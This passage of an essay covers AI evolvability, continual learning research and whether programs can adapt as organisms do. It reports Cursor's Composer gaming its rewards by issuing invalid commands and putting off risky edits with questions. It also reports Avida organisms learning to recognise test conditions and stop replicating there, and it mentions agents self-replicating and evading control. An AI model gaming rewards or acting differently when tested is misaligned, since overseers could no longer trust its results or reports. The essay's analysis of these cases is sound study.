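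If that happened, attempts to delete them would favour those hardest to find, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry expects an arms race rather than a catastrophe, because computer viruses and antivirus software have competed for decades without either side winning permanently, and parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. This is some evidence against the worst outcomes, but natural parasites and ordinary computer viruses can't redesign themselves.

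Müller and colleagues want regulation now, citing the precautionary principle that people shouldn't wait for scientific certainty when the damage could be irreversible. Boudry objects that precaution can also do harm. For example, several countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over blood clots, although COVID-19 caused far more of them. But both he and Müller's group support a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

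### Humans and AI as one individual

The biologist Paul Rainey asks whether people and AI could become parts of a new kind of individual, as bacteria became mitochondria. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), Rainey says that current language models persist and change without reproducing. On this view, a new release is more like an update to one long-lived system than an offspring. These models could change the conditions under which people evolve, but a human and a language model would not yet reproduce as a unit.

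That could change if children inherited AI along with their genes. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Rainey (2023) imagines a society that requires people to carry AI devices and copies the parents' algorithms to their children's devices. Human-AI pairs would then differ from one another, reproduce and resemble their parents, so selection could act on the pair.

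An experiment with bacteria shows how rules imposed from outside can have this effect. Researchers filled 60 small wells with equal numbers of red and green glowing bacteria, a mixture that looks yellow. Every 48 hours they kept the 30 yellowest mixtures and used two samples of about 100 cells from each to start the next 60. After 35 rounds they still had yellow mixtures. When they chose the 30 at random instead, the green bacteria, which grow faster, took over every time. Selection on whole mixtures had therefore overcome selection among the cells inside them.

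At 25 years per human generation, 35 rounds would take 875 years. Rainey's 2026 paper describes a quicker possibility, in which a company stores its routines and knowledge in an AI system, copies the system to new places and recruits people there. The new companies would resemble their parent, and market competition could favour the combinations of people and AI that produced the most successful offspring. In every known transition, the parts have lost much of their independence, and Rainey warns that people could end up like mitochondria, essential but subordinate. The argument is speculative, but the risk it describes doesn't require any AI system to escape.

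### Measuring how evolvable a system is

A regulator would need a way to recognise when an AI system is moving from breeding towards an ecosystem. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking for five properties:

- The system can copy itself or start new instances on its own.
- Its instructions, memories, tools, code or other features persist and pass to later versions.
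- Something changes those features, such as rewriting, further training or merging.
- Some variants do better than others, for instance on benchmarks, in the market or at evading control.
- The system can act on its surroundings, for example through a web browser or rented computers.

The model in the release example has at least three of these five, since its successors inherit features, vary and face selection. It cannot copy itself. An agent that could rent a server and install a modified version of itself there would have all five.

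Rana and Singh would forbid agents from acquiring cloud computing or deploying themselves without supervision, and would require shutdown tests planned in advance. The rules are clear, but most are prohibitions, and Rana and Singh don't say how much of each property is too much.

Their other main proposal is that developers keep lineage records of a system's instructions, memories, adapters, merges and other heritable parts. Such records could help settle part of the PNAS dispute. If researchers found a hidden tendency to game tests in one model, they could trace which models had inherited it and check whether those models had left more successors than similar models without it.

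## Learning after training, and the argument that organisms differ in kind

A crow learns throughout its life, but most AI models stop learning once their developers release them. Replacing a model with a better one doesn't change this, because the successor stops learning too. Some researchers think organisms would still differ from AI however much it learned. An organism has to keep itself alive, so some things are good for it and others bad, and in their view nothing is good or bad for a program.

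### Why developers fix the weights

In almost all applications, developers train a neural network and fix its weights before people use it, as Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) point out in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*. Continuing the training when new data arrive usually works badly, because the new data have either too much effect or too little. The common solution has been to train a new network from scratch on both the old and new data, which can cost millions of dollars for a large language model.

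Fixed weights also make a model easier to trust. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) notes that benchmark results, safety reviews and outside approvals apply only to one exact set of weights. Gabe Goodhart, who works on AI at IBM, makes a similar point in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*: "If it worked yesterday, it should work today." A model that kept learning might behave differently for different users.

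### What notes and long conversations can replace

A model with fixed weights can still adapt within a conversation, because the conversation so far is part of its input, or context. To carry lessons into later conversations, the harness can save them in text files and add the relevant ones to the context, but choosing the relevant ones is hard. *Coasean economics of agent swarms* criticizes Claude's memory system for often making it bring up unrelated details, such as the user's job search in an answer about fruit flies.

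Notes work very well for single facts. *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby et al., 2026) tested small Qwen3 models on invented facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. A model answered 91% of questions acceptably with the fact in its context, and 4% without it.

It is less clear whether notes can replace months of experience. People often need about six months in a job before they are really useful, and *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* considers whether a model could keep all six months in its context. The context would have to be enormous, and the model would have to use it well.

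*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight ways of adapting a model, mostly using Qwen3-8B. One of them leaves the weights alone and repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions based on its mistakes. This raised the model's performance on finance questions by almost 40%, but most of the gain disappeared once the method rewrote the instructions for biology. So a model can "forget" even when its weights never change. Written lessons worked better for an agent using an email program, raising its success rate from 32.4% to 46.5% on chains of three tasks where each depended on the one before. On chains of ten tasks, the agent hardly ever succeeded, with or without the lessons.

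### Catastrophic forgetting

Training a network on something new can make it abruptly lose what it learned before. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. It happens because the network uses the same weights for many purposes.

Suppose a network has two weights, *a* and *b*, and outputs *ax* + *by* for the input (*x*, *y*). It has learned to output 2 for (1, 1), using *a* = 1 and *b* = 1. It is then trained to output 3 for (1, 0). Since *y* is 0, this training changes only *a*, which rises to 3. The network is now right on the new input, but it outputs 4 instead of 2 for the old one. Setting *a* = 3 and *b* = −1 would make both outputs correct, but training on the new example alone never changes *b*.

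People forget too, but usually more gradually. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that the hippocampus stores new memories quickly in largely separate groups of cells, while the neocortex changes slowly, more like an artificial network.

O'Neill and colleagues measured forgetting by training a model with four billion weights on twenty invented facts, one after another. In some runs they used distillation, in which a "teacher" copy of the model sees the fact and a "student" copy learns to answer as the teacher does without seeing it. After the twentieth fact, they asked about the other nineteen:

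| How the model learned each fact | Correct answers about earlier facts |
|---|---|
| The same statement, repeated | 1% |
| Distillation using the teacher's answers | 13% |
| Distillation using the student's own answers | 27–31% |
| 24 varied examples | 46% |

These percentages come from stricter marking than the 91% for facts in the context, but the gap is still large. How well the model retained a fact depended mainly on how it learned the later facts. In a separate test with ten later facts, using varied examples to teach them raised accuracy on the earlier fact by 37.6 percentage points, while using varied examples for the earlier fact made no clear difference.

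Forgetting did not always erase the fact, either. O'Neill and colleagues looked at facts from the repeated-statement runs where the model now got every question about the fact wrong. Learning such a fact had made the model rate the statement as more likely, and typically 69% of that increase remained. Some of the knowledge was apparently still in the weights, but the model could no longer use it to answer the questions.

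### Loss of plasticity

Besides forgetting old things, a network can become worse at learning new ones. Dohare and colleagues demonstrated this loss of plasticity with a long series of picture-recognition tasks. In each task, a network learned to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses, from 1,200 pictures, then moved on to another pair. Later pairs were no harder than earlier ones, so a fall in accuracy meant the network was learning less well.

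On early tasks the networks reached up to 88% accuracy. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as a linear network, which can only add up weighted inputs, or worse. In another test, a network had to recognise a growing number of kinds of object, with five new kinds added at a time. At first its earlier training helped, but once it had to recognise all 100 kinds, it was 5% less accurate than a network trained from scratch.

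The most dramatic failure was in a simulated ant-like robot trained with a standard reinforcement-learning method. Its walking improved for about 3 million training steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps it failed every time, although its surroundings had not changed.

Inside the failing networks, many units had become inactive or nearly identical to one another. Dohare and colleagues therefore modified the training method so that it occasionally replaces the least useful unit with a new random one. It tracks each unit's usefulness with a running average:

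new usefulness = 0.99 × old usefulness + 0.01 × |output| × total size of the outgoing weights

A new unit's outgoing weights start at zero, so it can't disturb the network's answers before it has learned something. The method also protects new units from replacement for a while. Replacements are rare. With the settings *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* gives for one test, the method replaces about one unit in a 512-unit layer every 200 updates.

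This largely solved the problem in all three tests. Dohare and colleagues note that it also brings a little variation and selection into a single network's lifetime. They concluded that lasting plasticity requires a continuing source of randomness. That seems too strong, because in their own image tests a simple penalty on large weights, with no added randomness, kept a network learning well for at least 5,000 tasks.

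*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) reports the same problem in language models. The researchers trained models on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, they measured how quickly a copy of the model learned Vietnamese, which was not one of the eight.

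The smallest models, with 5 and 12 million weights, began to get worse at learning Vietnamese after the first cycle. A model with 83 million weights did so only after the seventh, or about 280 billion tokens. The largest, with 314 million, also declined eventually. Larger models lasted longer, but doubling the size less than doubled the time before decline. Leading models are far larger, so this may not yet be a practical problem for them. Size doesn't help with everything, however, since *CLaaS* (2026) cites research in which larger language models forgot *more*.

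*Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, by Prakash, He and colleagues, offers one explanation. When a network that has lost plasticity starts a new task, there are few directions left in which small changes to its weights would make a useful difference. Training works by making small changes, so it can do little to help the network learn the task.

### Newer ways to keep learning

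The most promising recent approach is probably self-distillation. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use one model as both teacher and student:

1. The teacher sees a question and an expert's answer. The student sees only the question.
2. The student writes its own answer.
3. At each token, training moves the student's probabilities for what comes next towards the teacher's.

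Training reduces the following measure of the difference between the teacher's probabilities *t* and the student's *s*, summed over all possible tokens:

difference = Σ *t* log(*t*/*s*)

If only two tokens are possible and the teacher gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a student that gives each 0.5 differs from the teacher by 0.19, using natural logarithms. If the student moves to 0.7 and 0.3, the difference falls to 0.03.

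The expert's answer makes the model a much better teacher. On a test of software tool use, the model solved 42% of the problems alone and 100% with an expert's answer to guide it. But the teacher still writes much as the original model does, so the student doesn't have to change much, which should reduce forgetting.

In the researchers' tests, a model trained with self-distillation learned three skills in turn (using tools, answering science questions and answering medical questions) without getting worse at the earlier ones. With ordinary training, the model got worse at earlier skills as it learned each new one. Self-distillation also taught the model about natural disasters in 2025, which happened after its original training. It answered 89% of questions about them correctly, compared with 80% after ordinary training. Self-distillation took about four times as long as ordinary training,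 and it didn't work well with a small model that was poor at learning from examples.

Organisms learn far more than three skills in a lifetime, however, and other experiments are less encouraging. In O'Neill and colleagues' tests, distillation using the student's own answers retained less than ordinary training on varied examples. *iSDFT* (2026) cites a study in which this kind of training increased forgetting. In the comparison of eight methods, only a modified version of self-distillation finished a series of three unrelated tasks at or above its starting score on all of them, but it did badly when facts changed. As it learned new facts from Wikipedia, its score on facts that had not changed fell from about 0.30 to 0.15.

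Reinforcement learning handled the changed facts better, but did poorly at predicting share prices from company reports, where luck makes the reward unreliable. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* concludes that no method handles every kind of change. Transformer quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicting that continual learning "gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. These results don't show that this will happen, but they come from fairly small models and are weak evidence about unpublished work at the leading laboratories.

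Test-time training has a more limited aim. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with three billion weights that keeps training on a text while reading it. After every 1,000 tokens or so, the model adjusts some of the weights in the last quarter of its layers to predict the text better. Other weights stay fixed to protect what it learned before.

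An ordinary model processes all the preceding text for each new token, which gets slower as the text grows. This one processes only about the last 8,000 tokens and uses its changed weights for the rest. With 128,000 tokens of text, it was 2.7 times as fast as an ordinary model and made equally good use of the extra length. But it starts each new text from the same original weights, so it learns within one long document without building up experience over a lifetime.

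### A model that learns from its users

At least one company already updates a model's weights from everyday use. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, retrains its coding model Composer as often as every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the process in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. The company collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards and adjusts all the weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if performance has not declined significantly.

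In a test with real users, the updated model's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. The gains are small, but they were measured in actual work rather than on a benchmark. An earlier model that suggests code as people type learned in a similar way. According to Cursor, it made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

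Composer also found ways to cheat. The company had been discarding sessions in which the model gave an invalid command to one of its tools, so Composer learned to give invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail to avoid the penalty. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. In both cases, people noticed and changed the rewards.

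This is learning after release, but it differs somewhat from an animal's. Each update produces a new shared version that has learned from many people's sessions, and staff decide what counts as success. In some ways the process resembles a rapid series of successors more than one individual gaining experience.

### Could a program ever adapt as an organism does?

Suppose researchers solved all these problems, so that a model could keep learning for decades. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, argue that it would still lack something that even bacteria have. Their argument runs roughly like this:

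1. Organisms maintain themselves. Things can therefore be good or bad for them, and they have goals of their own.
2. In pursuing those goals, they find new uses for things around them, and nobody could list all these uses in advance.
3. A program can work only within the range of possibilities that its makers defined.
4. A program therefore can't find truly new uses for things, and can't adapt or evolve as organisms do.

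A cell maintains itself by making its own parts, including the enzymes that drive its chemical reactions and the membrane that holds it together. The reactions supply what the cell needs to make more enzymes. If this cycle stops, the cell dies, so food is good for it and poison is bad. None of this requires a mind, and Roli and colleagues say only that the cell selects among possible actions partly because of its internal organisation.

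Their everyday example is a screwdriver. People designed it for turning screws, but it can also open a tin of paint, wedge a door or scrape putty off a window. An engine block can serve as a paperweight, hold bottles of wine in its cylinders or crack coconuts on one of its corners. One use doesn't follow from another. You can know that an engine block is heavy enough to be a paperweight without knowing that its corners can crack coconuts.

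Suppose a robot's goal is to open a coconut and it has only the engine block. It might bump into the block and detect that it is hard and sharp. Roli and colleagues ask how the robot would recognize that this matters if nobody has programmed it with the idea that hard, sharp things break coconuts. If opening the coconut takes several such steps and none of them brings visible progress, they think the robot could succeed only by blind luck.

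They use the same reasoning to explain why artificial-life simulations level off. In Avida, for instance, programs can exploit a new source of food only because people built the possibility into the simulation.

### Finding a use without a list

A program doesn't need a complete list of a screwdriver's uses to find one that the program's makers never thought of, though probably nobody can write such a list. AlphaGo Zero, for example, had no list of good moves, only rules and a way to search.

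*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects researchers' own accounts of evolving programs that surprised them. Some digital organisms exploited bugs that nobody knew about, and others adapted in ways the researchers hadn't expected.

In one example, researchers wanted gaits for a six-legged robot that kept each foot on the ground for different amounts of time. They assumed the robot could not walk without its feet touching the ground, but the program turned it upside down and had it walk on its elbows, a use of elbows that nobody had listed.

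In another case, Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms in Avida from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each new mutant in a separate environment and removed it if it reproduced faster than its parent. The organisms soon evolved to recognise the inputs used in the test and stop reproducing there, while still reproducing quickly in the main population.

Roli and colleagues anticipate this sort of reply. They say a program can surprise people without creating anything new, because its behaviour still follows from its code and inputs. Ofria's simulation did contain, at least implicitly, everything needed for the trick.

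But if "defined in advance" includes everything that the rules implicitly allow, no behaviour of a program could count against the premise. By the same standard, everything a cell does is also defined in advance, since the fixed laws of chemistry implicitly allow it. To maintain the distinction between organisms and programs, Roli and colleagues would have to show that organisms do something no computation could reproduce, and the fact that people can't list the uses of a screwdriver doesn't show that.

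They also appeal to the biologist Robert Rosen, who argued that every formal model of an organism leaves out some of its behaviour. But they accept that people can always extend a model to include what was missing, without ever finishing. Even if every particular model is limited in this way, it doesn't follow that there is a limit on what programs can learn.

In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2023) makes a related objection to a book by Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, who argue that nobody can fully model the human brain and nervous system. Rapaport replies that they show this to be impossible only in practice, with current mathematics, not in principle. Roli and colleagues similarly limit their conclusion to AI based on ordinary computation and say they are open to other approaches.

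The coconut example is also dated. It assumes that a robot must either get the right rule from its programmers or act at random. A language model can learn from text that hard edges break shells, without anyone programming the rule. Novelty search could solve a deceptive maze while ignoring the exit, so a search can succeed without following a programmed plan or relying on blind luck. Roli and colleagues would reply that the training data and the maze already limited what was possible. They did, but a crow's body and surroundings also limit what it can do.

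### What the new proofs show

Mathematics is a clearer test because Roli and colleagues made a specific claim about it. They wrote that a finished proof is a chain of deductions, but that finding one requires insights, and "the insight itself is not algorithmic". They quote the mathematician Andrew Wiles, who compared his work on Fermat's last theorem to stumbling around a dark room until he found the light switch.

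In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with Anthropic's Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Claude is a program running on ordinary computers, so if finding the proof took insight, at least some of it may have come from an algorithm. If it didn't take insight, then mathematicians can make great discoveries without the kind that Roli and colleagues had in mind.

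Alpöge guided much of the work, so one could still credit him with the insights. It is harder to credit a person with the results OpenAI published a month earlier. Its model solved or made progress on 372 of the roughly 4,000 mathematics problems it was given, mostly from a single prompt each with no further guidance, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026).

These proofs are strong evidence that programs can produce new ideas, but people still chose the problems.

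### Having something at stake

The premise about self-maintenance still holds. An upside-down robot and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis are both new, but the programs that produced them had no use for them. Claude would have kept running if it had failed to find the proof, because people supply its chips and electricity and repair what breaks. Even the language model that repaired a damaged copy of itself did so because researchers had given it that task.

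Roli and colleagues are also right that designers supply the measure of success, as they did for nearly every system in the earlier sections. Composer shows why this matters. The model could earn a better score by giving a broken command, and it had nothing of its own to lose if the user's problem remained unsolved, whereas an animal that learned to feel full without eating would starve.

It is less clear that a system must maintain itself to have goals. Roli and colleagues say that an AI system's inputs entirely determine its outputs, while an organism also acts from its own history and organisation. But two language models can answer the same question differently because training gave them different weights. If the training data count as inputs, an animal's past experiences should count too. Animals don't choose their most basic goals either; they feel hunger because of natural selection,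 much as a program seeks reward because of training.

The remaining difference is whom the goals serve. Hunger usually helps keep an animal alive, whereas a coding model's goals are supposed to help its users. Jaeger particularly emphasises this difference in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023), arguing that living systems can set their own goals because they manufacture themselves. In an interview with Brain Inspired (*BI 241 Johannes Jaeger*, 2026), he also emphasised judgement about what is relevant, including which problems are worth solving.

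This difference in kind may be real without limiting how well programs adapt. Roli and colleagues consider the objection that nobody could tell a true agent from a program that imitates one perfectly. They answer that their account explains more about organisms, including how organisms repair themselves. That is a good reason for biologists to use the account, but it doesn't show that a program with nothing at stake must do worse in its surroundings.

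People also might not want to remove the difference. Roli and colleagues suggest that researchers might one day build robots from living cells, and that these robots could have goals of their own. They are curious about this but also apprehensive, because people might not be able to control a machine that chose its own goals.
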